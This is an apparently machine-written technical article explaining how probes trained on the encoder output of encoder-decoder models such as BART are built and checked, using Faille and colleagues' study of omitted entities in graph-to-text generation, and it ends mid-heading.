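# Probing the encoder of an encoder-decoder language model for what the decoder fails to say

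## Encoders, decoders and missing content

An encoder-decoder language model is a pair of neural networks that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one or a recording into a transcript. The first network, the encoder, converts the input into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The second, the decoder, generates the output from those vectors, one piece at a time. Sometimes the output omits or garbles part of the input. Because the vectors are the single point where the work passes from one network to the other, researchers try to work out which network failed by training small classifiers, called probes, on them.

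Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, give a small example of such a failure. Their input is a graph of facts about Nurhan Atasoy, a Turkish art historian. It contains five triples, each with a subject, a property and an object: Atasoy won the State Award for Superior Achievement, she was born in Reşadiye, she lives in Istanbul, she lives in Turkey, and Istanbul has a population density of 2691.0. Faille and colleagues wrote the triples in one line of text, with no markers between them, and fed it to BART, a 2020 encoder-decoder model that they had trained further on graphs paired with descriptions.

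### From tokens to text

A tokeniser first splits the line into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (a rare name like Reşadiye usually becomes several tokens). The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position, since the later layers would otherwise have no information about word order. The resulting vectors then pass through a transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation.

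The vectors go up through a stack of encoder layers, six in the original transformer. In each layer a step called self-attention mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. For self-attention, the layer multiplies every vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key sets how much the first takes from the second. The layer divides these products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, turns them into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and adds up the values in those proportions:

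$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each layer runs several copies of this in parallel (eight in the original), each with different matrices, and adds the result to its input vector.

The top layer produces the encoder output, which is one vector per token. Each vector is 1,024 numbers long in the BART model that Faille and colleagues used. The vector at the position of "Turkey" can also contain information about "residence" and "Nurhan_Atasoy", and the vectors at those positions can contain information about "Turkey". A search for Turkey in the encoder output therefore has to cover more than one position.

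The encoder runs once per input, while the decoder runs once for every output token. Decoder layers also have self-attention, but it is masked so that each position uses only tokens already written. A cross-attention step between self-attention and the feed-forward network then gives the decoder information about the input. It uses the same formula as above, but the queries come from the decoder's own vectors $X$ and the keys and values come from the encoder output $H$.

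$$Q=XW_Q,\qquad K=HW_K,\qquad V=HW_V$$

No mask applies here, so every decoder position can attend to all of $H$. When the decoder is generating a sentence that calls for a person's name, much of the attention weight should ideally fall on the positions of "Nurhan_Atasoy".

At the top of the decoder, a linear map and another softmax give a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and a decoding strategy picks one. Greedy decoding, which Faille and colleagues used for their main experiments, always takes the most probable token:

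$$y_t=\arg\max_{v}\;P(v\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},H)$$

In greedy decoding, the decoder adds the most probable token to the text and repeats this step until the most probable token is the end-of-text marker. With fixed weights, the same encoder output always produces the same text. Other strategies keep several candidate texts at once (beam search) or sample from the more probable tokens (top-k and top-p sampling).

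Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, put the whole computation in a line:

$$\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{w})=Dec\left(f(Enc(\mathbf{w})_n)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the input, $n$ is the top encoder layer and $f$ is a final rescaling step that many models apply. The input appears only inside $Enc$. Within each half of the model, additive connections carry earlier vectors forward from layer to layer, but as Langedijk and colleagues point out, none of them runs from the encoder into the decoder. Input information about Atasoy's country of residence can therefore reach the decoder only through $H$, and if the encoder mapped two different graphs to the same $H$, the decoder would write the same text for both. A correct word in the output doesn't prove that the encoder passed the information on, because a model trained on plenty of text about Istanbul might guess "Turkey" without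 using the triple. When the model fails to state the country, either the encoderyielded an $H$ that lacked what the decoder needed, or the decoder didn't use what $H$ contained.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that decoder-only models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen have no encoder or cross-attention and use a single stack of layers to read the prompt and continue it. In Google's Gemma 3, which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares with a related encoder-decoder model, the input is part of that prompt, so there is no handover where one could look for the missing content.

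Decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoders for general purposes, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, but encoder-decoders are still used where input and output are clearly separate. Speech recognition is the clearest example. In March, Cohere (2026) released Transcribe, an encoder-decoder with two billion parameters that covers 14 languages. Cohere put more than 90% of the parameters into the encoder and kept the decoder small because it has to run again for each token. The company claims first place on a public leaderboard, with an average word error rate of 5.42%, according to The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*. *FireRedASR2S* (2026) describes another such recogniser, trained on about 200,000 hours of audio. In these models the encoder output has one vector per short stretch of sound, and the rest of the path is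 much as above. For translation, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, built both a decoder-only model and an encoder-decoder that translates from 1,600 languages into 250. A few recent general-purpose models are also encoder-decoders. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) reports that encoder-decoders converted from the decoder-only Gemma 2 did substantially better than the original models after instruction tuning. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, repeated the conversion with Gemma 3 and added images and longer inputs. T5Gemma 2 merges the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one step that takes keys and values from both $X$ and $H$, but the input still reaches the decoder only as encoder output. Frequent access to that output seems to matter, because when Zhang and colleagues kept cross-attention in only one of every six decoder layers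 of an earlier model, the average benchmark score fell from 47.8 to 46.5.

### Omission, distortion, hallucination

BART's text about Atasoy is fluent and about half right. It includes her birthplace, her city and the population density of Istanbul, but it calls her "Guran Ataturk", misnames her prize as the State Award for "Superior_Excellence", and leaves out Turkey.

The missing country is an omission, a piece of the input that should appear in the output but doesn't. The name and the prize are distortions, pieces of the input that appear in a partly wrong form. Faille and colleagues count misspelt names, wrong numbers and wrong units of measurement as distortions. A hallucination is output that the input does not support. The Atasoy text contains no clear hallucination. The name Guran Ataturk is a distortion because it stands where Atasoy's name should and bears some resemblance to it,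 although a reader without the graph would surely think it belonged to an invented person.

An omission is more awkward to study than the other two because it has no location in the text. A researcher can examine the cross-attention weights at the step where the decoder wrote "Guran", but there is no such step for Turkey, because some other token was more probable at every step until the text ended. To study the omission, a researcher has to start from the input and check what became of each entity.

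The categories are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. Faille and colleagues gave their annotators no formal threshold between omission and distortion, and they print cases where the annotators disagreed. One graph gives 1959 as the year NASA selected the astronaut Alan Shepard. Two generated texts both say that he graduated in 1957 and joined NASA "the same year". In one text, 1959 was marked as correctly mentioned, and in the other as distorted, though strictly neither text has the right year. Any probe trained on such labels is learning from inconsistent judgements.

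Even so, distinguishing the three kinds of error is useful in practice because models differ in which ones they make. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) checked by hand what two models wrote for the same 110 graphs from WebNLG, the collection of graphs and descriptions on which Faille and colleagues had trained BART. One model was T5-large, an encoder-decoder with under a billion parameters that Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. The other was Nemotron-3-Ultra, a decoder-only model with 550 billion parameters that was given three examples in its prompt.

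| Outputs with at least one such error, of 110 | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted triple | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong name, value or relation | 10 | 0 |
| Unsupported addition | 3 | 9 |

Priyanka and colleagues count whole triples as omitted, while Faille and colleagues count entities, so the two studies' omission rates are not directly comparable. The additions were plausible details that the graph doesn't state. In the full set of outputs, for example, a model wrote "county seat" where the graph had only "largest city". Omissions were also more common with larger graphs. An automatic judge that agreed well with the human labels on omissions flagged a missing triple in 3% of T5-large outputs for graphs of one or two triples, and in 27% for graphs of four or more. The Atasoy graph has five triples.

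The comparison can't show that the encoder-decoder design caused T5-large's omissions. The two models differ in size by a factor of several hundred, one was fine-tuned and the other only prompted, and Priyanka and colleagues did not fine-tune any decoder-only model that could separate the effects of these differences. The counts are small, but they do support the narrower point that a model can often omit content and seldom add any, or the reverse, so a finding about the source of one error may not hold for another.

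### Two questions for a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers freeze the model, run inputs through it to collect the vectors, and train the classifier on them. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information related to that property, with some caveats about how the probe is trained and checked.

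A probe for missing entities can predict either of two properties from the encoder output. A content probe predicts whether an entity is in the input. For the Atasoy graph, it would have to distinguish Turkey, which is in the graph, from Norway, which isn't. Its labels come from the input alone, so it can be trained without running the decoder. A failure probe predicts whether the output will omit an entity that is in the input, for example whether the text will leave out Turkey but include Istanbul. Its labels come from the output, so somebody has to run the decoder over many inputs and mark what is missing.

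If the content probe succeeds on cases where the text omits the entity, the encoder output still contained information about Turkey when the decoder started, so the decoder may be at fault for not verbalising it. If the failure probe succeeds, something in the encoder output already distinguished the bad cases from the good ones before any text was generated, and many readers will conclude that the problem began in the encoder. Faille and colleagues draw this conclusion. They trained both kinds of probe, using the content probe only as an upper bound on how well the failure probe could do, and took the failure probe's success to mean that the encoder gives a weaker signal for omitted entities and is responsible for some of the loss. They also grant that probing is correlational, and they suggest intervening on the vectors as a next step.

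Both probes can succeed on the same vectors. A researcher who interprets each result in the way just described would then have to blame the decoder for a missing word based on one result and the encoder for the same missing word based on the other.

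## How a probe is built and checked

Content probes and failure probes are built by the same procedure and differ only in their labels. Either can score well for reasons unrelated to how the encoder handled the missing entity, and most of these reasons are the same for both.

### From encoder output to score

The researcher freezes the model and stores the encoder output $H$, a matrix with one row per token, for each of several thousand inputs. For a failure probe, an annotator or a matching program then labels each case. The label can apply to a whole graph (its text omits something) or to one entity in a graph (its text omits Turkey). If the label applies to one entity, the classifier's input must also include a vector for that entity, because the same graph can have different labels for Turkey and Istanbul.

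Graphs differ in length, and a standard classifier needs an input of fixed size. The usual solution is mean pooling, which averages the $T$ rows of $H$ into one vector:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}h_i$$

Faille and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors twice, first over the tokens of each entity or property and then over those averages. This keeps a long name from outweighing a short one. Other options are to take the largest value in each dimension or use the vector of a single special token.

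Averaging the encoder's output vectors discards their order, though some of the information about position and neighbours that self-attention mixed into each vector can survive. Averaging also dilutes information held in only a few vectors. If "Turkey" takes up two of sixty tokens, anything specific to those two vectors reaches the average at a thirtieth of its strength. The decoder can avoid this dilution because cross-attention can put nearly all its weight on those two positions. If a probe on the average fails to find some information, that is therefore only weak evidence that the information was unavailable to the decoder.

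A small attention layer inside the probe avoids some of this. It learns a vector $u$ along with the classifier and uses it to weight the tokens:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(u^{\top}h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u^{\top}h_j)},\qquad \tilde h=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

In part of *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used attention pooling to summarise the words of a phrase. The drawback of attention pooling is that it gives the probe more freedom to fit its training data.

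The simplest classifier on top is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the pooled vector $x$ and squashes it into a probability:

$$P(\text{omitted}\mid x)=\sigma(w^{\top}x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. *Grounding Probes*, a recent paper on detecting hallucinations, follows this method closely. It averages the vectors, puts every dimension on the same scale, penalises large weights and makes the two classes count equally. A two-layer probe adds a hidden layer, $\sigma(w_2^{\top}g(W_1x)+b)$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero.

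Researchers disagree about whether to use a linear probe or a more complex one. A two-layer probe can compute the answer itself from simpler information in the vectors, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a linear one. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also reports the opposite argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is there. Linear probes do miss some information. In *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023), a procedure for erasing gender bias from word vectors left bias that a linear probe couldn't detect. The probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, which alone would suggest the bias was gone, but two measures based on similarities between the vectors, with no classifier to train, barely changed (from 1.17 to 1.13 and from 0.638 to 0.601).

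The last step is to score the probe on cases it wasn't trained on, and here plain accuracy misleads badly when omissions are rare. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 entities, that the texts omit 50 of them, and that a probe gives these answers:

| | Probe predicts "omitted" | Probe predicts "verbalised" |
|---|---|---|
| Actually omitted (50) | 30 | 20 |
| Actually verbalised (950) | 40 | 910 |

The probe is right 940 times, an accuracy of 94%. A classifier that answers "verbalised" every time, without looking at any vector, gets 95%. Two other metrics rank them properly. With omission as the positive class, $TP$ (true positives) is 30, $FP$ (false positives) 40, $FN$ (false negatives) 20 and $TN$ (true negatives) 910, while $P$ and $N$ are the sizes of the two classes:

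$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=\frac{60}{120}=0.50$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P}+\frac{TN}{N}\right)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{50}+\frac{910}{950}\right)\approx 0.78$$

The lazy classifier gets an F1 of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. F1 also depends on how common omissions are. With the same error rates, the probe in the table would reach an F1 of about 0.73 on a test set where the texts omitted half of the entities, while its balanced accuracy would not change. Many recent studies report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Chance is again 0.5.

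### Keeping training and test cases apart

The reliability of a balanced accuracy of 0.78 depends on how the data were split into training and test sets. If the same entities appear in both, the probe may be reproducing the labels it learned for them.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured how the train-test split affects hallucination probes, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On a Llama model, one two-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.765 when all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when the questions were divided at random. On a Mistral model, the figures were 0.681 and 0.867. Some of the gap may come from also switching from cross-validation to a single test set. Another method in the same comparison gained only about 0.01 to 0.02, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the probe.

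Leakage can also push a score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. A random split separated many pairs, leaving one example in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, far below chance. Splitting by pair raised it to 0.56. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports leakage that lowered one probe's score and raised another's. The first scored 21.75% because 74% of its test replies had their partner in training, and the second scored 84.5% on a test set that contained exact negations of its training rows. The paper recommends splitting by whatever unit generates the rows, then counting the units that appear on both sides to confirm there are none.

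When a probe is built to detect omissions, no entity or graph should appear in both the training and test data. A researcher who lists one graph's triples in several orders to obtain more texts, as Faille and colleagues did, must put all the versions in the same set. For some probes, this kind of grouping makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed five models for errors in reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. The probes also scored above 0.91 on types of error absent from their training data.

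### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The easiest check on a probe is to shuffle the training labels among the cases and train it again. No real pattern now connects the vectors to the labels, so the score should drop to chance. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the evaluation. Repeating the shuffle also shows how much scores vary by chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), ten shuffles on a two-way task gave average accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502.

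Papers often use such results to support larger claims. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that extract confidential text from a model's prompt, found shuffled-label scores close to 0.5 and concluded that its probes had not just memorised particular samples. That is a fair conclusion about samples, but a probe can also memorise kinds of input, and shuffling the labels does not test for that.

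Shuffling the labels case by case can fail to distinguish a probe that only recognises an entity from one that detects a flaw in how the encoder represents it. If forty graphs in a dataset mention Turkey, the shuffle labels some of them "omitted" and others "verbalised", with no connection between the training labels and the test labels. Recognising Turkey then doesn't help the probe predict the test labels, so it scores at chance however well it has memorised the training cases. But if the model omits Turkey almost every time in the real data, a probe that recognises Turkey and always predicts "omitted" will do very well on the true labels. Both kinds of probe would therefore succeed on the true labels and fail on the shuffled ones.

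Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test that does measure this kind of memory. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 model that represents each word in its context. For the control task they drew one random tag $C(v)$ for each word type $v$ in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave it to every occurrence of that word in training and test alike:

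$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big)$$

A control task gives each word an arbitrary tag, such as "adverb", that stays the same throughout the corpus. The probe can predict the tag only if it identifies the word from its vector and has memorized the word's tag. It can do no better than chance on words that never occurred in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

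| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. The control task shows that the large probe could have got most of its score by memorising a label for each word. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training, then the most popular way to restrain a probe) did not. Hewitt and Liang also found that the large probe often labelled a proper noun ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They suspected that it was combining separate cues for "proper noun" and "plural", which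 the linear probe was less able to do.

Shuffling labels is easily confused with running a control task. *Refit the Probe* reports its label shuffle under the heading of selectivity, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a control task simply as assigning random labels to inputs. Hewitt and Liang specify that they assign random labels to word types, not to single examples. Faille and colleagues randomised their training labels, so memorised entities have to be excluded in some other way.

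Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal way to solve the task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The likely problem is the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone, because vectors that make word identity easy to read will raise it for any probe.

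Belinkov adds that it is unclear how to apply the idea to properties of a whole sentence, or by extension a graph, rather than to words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a way. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, transplanted into another run of the model, will rescue the answer. States early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control measures how well the probe can exploit position by giving all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps position as predictive as before but removes any other signal. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for the other.

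This would suit omissions well with "entity" in place of "position". Giving each entity a fixed random label would measure how well the probe can do just by recognising an entity, such as Turkey. Shuffling the true labels within each entity's cases would preserve that entity's omission rate and show whether the probe can distinguish, for example, the graphs where the model omits Turkey from those where it doesn't.

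### Random encoders and input-only classifiers

A probe may also succeed because the encoder's input already contains the information, regardless of how the encoder processes it. To test for this, a researcher can replace the encoder's weights with random numbers, run the same inputs through it and train a new probe on the results. The new probe's score can't be due to anything the encoder learned in training.

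Probes on random encoders do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's own second layer. Selectivity was lower on the untrained network (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity there. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) also found that random models preserve mostly word identity. Its probes on random models did better than always guessing the most common class, but far worse than its probes on trained models. In *No Training Required* (2019), random sentence encoders were competitive with trained ones on tasks that depend mostly on spotting certain words.

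A probe can detect whether Turkey is in a graph from word identity alone, and a network can preserve word identity without having learned anything. A content probe might therefore succeed on a random encoder, in which case success on the trained encoder would be no great achievement. This would not show that the trained encoder lacks the information. The comparison matters more for a failure probe. If the probe predicts omissions as well from a random encoder as from the trained one, it has found something about the inputs but nothing about how the trained encoder represents them.

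If a probe fails on a random encoder, the label could still depend on a simple cue, such as the number of triples, because the encoder may scramble that cue too thoroughly for the probe to recover it. The more direct test is a classifier that gets only features of the input and no encoder vectors. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) trained the same probe on word vectors that contain no context, which shows how well the words alone predict the label. For omissions, the features could be the entity's name, its position, its frequency in the training data and the size of the graph.

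An earlier study reported 95.1% accuracy for a probe that detected, from a language model's hidden states, whether the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. *PRISM* (2026) trained a classifier on only the word counts of the same sentences. It reached 96.5%, and its strongest features were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The probe's accuracy was therefore no evidence of an inner state beyond the wording of the sentences.

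Other probes do better than classifiers that use only the text, though sometimes by a small margin. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared a failure probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both sizes of model tested, while the text classifier had 0.78 on one and 0.77 on the other. The text classifier combined many decision trees. A linear classifier on the same features did worse, so using it as the only baseline would have overstated the probe's advantage. The margin was wider in *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probed for the capabilities that a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got 79.09% of the labels right, and three text-only baselines got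 about 62%.

### Description length

Voita and Titov argued that a probe's accuracy barely differs between real and control tasks, or between trained and random encoders. They proposed also measuring the effort needed to achieve that accuracy.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that predicts the labels well, the message can be short, because a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and large when $p$ is near 0. But Bob has no trained probe at first, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

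Their "online" code handles this by training as it goes. Alice sends the first small block of labels with no model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out:

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

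Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on them. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time. The code is short if the probe needs few examples, and longer if the probe has to memorise thousands of cases, because its mistakes along the way add to the length. A second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights directly in the code length, and the two methods gave largely similar results.

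*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* compared accuracy with code length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which doesn't use context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was also longer for the random tags, at 267 kilobits against 163. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was never shorter for them. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. Probes for the real tags kept 33 to 75 units in each of the later layers, while probes for the random tags kept 137 to 481.

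Online code length also distinguished trained encoders from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On a different set of part-of-speech data, probes on the first layer of ELMo were 97.8% accurate for a trained model and 95.7% for a randomised one, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, respectively.

When omissions are rare, the baseline must account for their frequency. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits with no model, but only about 286 bits if the receiver knows that 5% of entities are omitted, so a probe has to beat 286. A short code also doesn't identify the rule that the probe found. If the model tended to drop whatever came last in the graph, a probe that detected position would compress the labels well. Code length measures how easily the labels can be extracted from the vectors, so the input-only comparison is still necessary.

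### Correlated features and the encoding probe

In his review, Belinkov points out that a score depends on the probe, the probed model and the data used to train each, so a figure such as 87.8 can't be judged high or low on its own. He recommends a lower and an upper bound for every experiment, a control suited to the property, and a measure of complexity if the question is how easily a classifier can extract the property. He thinks probes support relative claims, such as that one layer yields a property more readily than another, much better than absolute claims about the quality of a representation.

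None of these checks removes Belinkov's main objection, which is that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. With Ravichander and Hovy, he trained models on data in which some property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. To find out what a model uses, Belinkov recommends intervening on its vectors.

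Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, took up a different weakness, which is that properties come in bundles. Many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may really be detecting words. Their "encoding probe" runs in the opposite direction from an ordinary one. It takes a list of candidate features $Y$ and predicts the model's vectors from them by ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients. The measure is the share of variation in the vectors that the features fail to explain:

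$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2$$

They then removed one group of features, refitted the regression and measured how much $UV$ rose. The rise is what that group contributes beyond all the others. If grammar adds nothing once word identity is included, removing it does not raise $UV$, even if an ordinary probe can predict grammar well.

The first experiment used three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: the base model, one tuned for speech recognition and one tuned to identify speakers. The features were acoustic measurements, speech sounds and the speaker's identity, for about 230,000 short frames of audiobook recordings. Ordinary probes on the base model got a balanced accuracy of 94.5% for the speaker and 70.3% for the speech sound, each at its best layer. But in the encoding probe, acoustics and speech sounds each explained more of the model's vectors than the speaker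 did, both in the base model and in the version tuned for speech recognition. In the top layers of the speaker-tuned model, the speaker explained almost everything and speech sounds explained almost none of the variation. An ordinary probe could still predict speech sounds from those layers at well above the baseline.

The second experiment compared grammatical features with word meaning in wav2vec2 and in BERT, a text encoder. Word features contributed more, but removing the grammatical features raised the unexplained share in every model, even when the word features were kept. So word features do not fully explain the success of ordinary grammar probes.

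Comparisons between groups of features are less reliable than those results make them seem. The word features had 100 dimensions and the acoustic ones 25. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word features to 25 dimensions, only about 57% of their contribution remained on average. They put more trust in comparing the same feature across models. The regression is also linear and shows only correlation.

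These experiments were not designed to study omissions, but the method could clearly be used for that. A researcher could predict the encoder output from the entity, its position, its frequency and the size of the graph, then add a feature for whether the text omits the entity. If the added feature explained no further variation, a failure probe on the same vectors would probably be relying on the other features. If it explained a little, the result would be harder to interpret, because cross-attention multiplies the encoder output by learned matrices, which can amplify a direction that accounts for very little of the variation.

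## The study of omitted entities in text generated from data

Faille and colleagues guessed that if BART is going to leave an entity out of its text, the encoder output should already show some sign of it. They built two probes to look for such a sign, and both found one. They also ran several of the checks described above and published most of the numbers, so a reader can work out fairly precisely what the evidence supports.

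### Graphs, texts and labels

The main model was the large version of BART, which has 400 million parameters and twelve layers each in the encoder and decoder. Faille and colleagues fine-tuned it on the WebNLG training set, which pairs graphs from DBpedia (a database extracted from Wikipedia) with descriptions written by crowdworkers. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human-written descriptions, was 0.31 on the WebNLG test set. Other teams' BART systems, which had extra pretraining, scored higher in WebNLG's 2020 competition, so this model probably omits more than they did.

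They used as inputs all 16,657 WebNLG graphs and 6,000 from KELM, a collection of Wikidata graphs with machine-written descriptions. The KELM graphs and part of the WebNLG test set were unlike anything in BART's fine-tuning data. BART sometimes writes a different text when the same triples are given in a different order, so they also added up to six random reorderings of each graph. This produced 93,488 inputs, from which they kept the 71,644 graph-text pairs with distinct texts.

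An algorithm from *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021) labelled all of these pairs. It finds which of a graph's entities a text mentions and treats the rest as missing. An entity linker first connects names in the text to DBpedia entries. A string matcher then compares short runs of words with each entity's name and accepts a match if the edit distance, scaled by length, is at most 0.4. Another tool works out what the pronouns refer to, and the algorithm assigns any leftover pronoun to the graph's main entity. A date parser puts all dates in one format. On 25,173 texts with hand-marked mentions, the algorithm had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.75.

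If the algorithm misses every mention of an entity, it wrongly reports that entity as omitted. In an example from Faille's doctoral thesis, *Data-Based Natural Language Generation* (2023), a generated text correctly gives FC Terek Grozny as one of the footballer Aleksandr Prudnikov's clubs, but the algorithm matches "Grozny" to the city and lists the club as missing. In 2021, Faille and colleagues checked the reported omissions by hand for five text generators. The share of false alarms ranged from 13% for one of the weakest systems to 100% for RALI, a rule-based one. RALI's 51 flagged texts involved only nine entities, so the algorithm kept failing on the same few names.

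For the 2024 study, three master's students therefore spent 587 hours going through 12,886 of the flagged texts and marking each entity as mentioned, omitted or distorted. On a sample of 100 texts, Cohen's kappa for pairs of students ranged from 0.56 to 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Faille and colleagues call this substantial, which somewhat overstates the lower figure.

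The students found an omission in 6,249 texts and a distortion in 6,518, and many texts had both. Of the 5,526 flagged texts generated from WebNLG training graphs, only 1,892 contained either error. Against the students' labels, the algorithm's precision for omissions was 0.52 and its recall 0.66. The true recall is probably lower, because nobody checked the texts the algorithm hadn't flagged. Faille and colleagues acknowledge this bias and base their main results on the students' labels.

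Faille and colleagues kept only texts with at least one omission for the probes, and put 70% of them in the training set and 15% each in the development and test sets. The omission probe can therefore show how the entities that BART drops differ from those it keeps, in texts where it drops something. Faille and colleagues sometimes describe the result as a difference between these graphs and graphs that BART describes in full, but the probe can't show that because the data included no texts that name everything in their graphs.

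### Four decoding strategies, one decoder

Before studying the encoder, they tested whether the decoding strategy caused the omissions. They ran BART on the 1,779 graphs of the WebNLG test set with greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and top-p sampling. The algorithm found omissions in 844 of the greedy texts and in 974 to 985 of the texts from each of the other three strategies. The students also labelled the texts from all four strategies for 500 of the graphs.

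To compare two decoding strategies on the same graph, Faille and colleagues divided the number of entities that both texts omit by the number that at least one omits. If greedy decoding omits Turkey and beam search omits Turkey and Istanbul, the overlap is one half. On the hand labels, the mean overlap ranged from 0.53 to 0.63 for omissions and from 0.69 to 0.81 for distortions, depending on the pair of strategies. They concluded that the decoding strategy was probably not the main cause of omissions and decided to examine BART's encoder.

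That inference leaves out the decoder network. All four strategies use probabilities from the same network and differ only in how they pick tokens. If the decoder network gives "Turkey" a low probability at every step, all four will tend to omit it, however good the encoder output is. A faulty decoder network would therefore produce the same agreement between strategies.

The cases where decoding strategies disagreed are more informative. An overlap of around 0.6 means that the set of omitted entities often changed while the encoder output stayed the same. When one strategy omitted an entity and another named it, the encoder output alone didn't determine whether the entity was omitted. Unless the decoder guessed, the encoder output contained enough information for it to name the entity.

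The settings may also have caused some omissions. Faille and colleagues capped the texts generated by greedy decoding at 100 tokens, which could cut off the end of a long description regardless of what the two networks had done.

### The parameter-free probe

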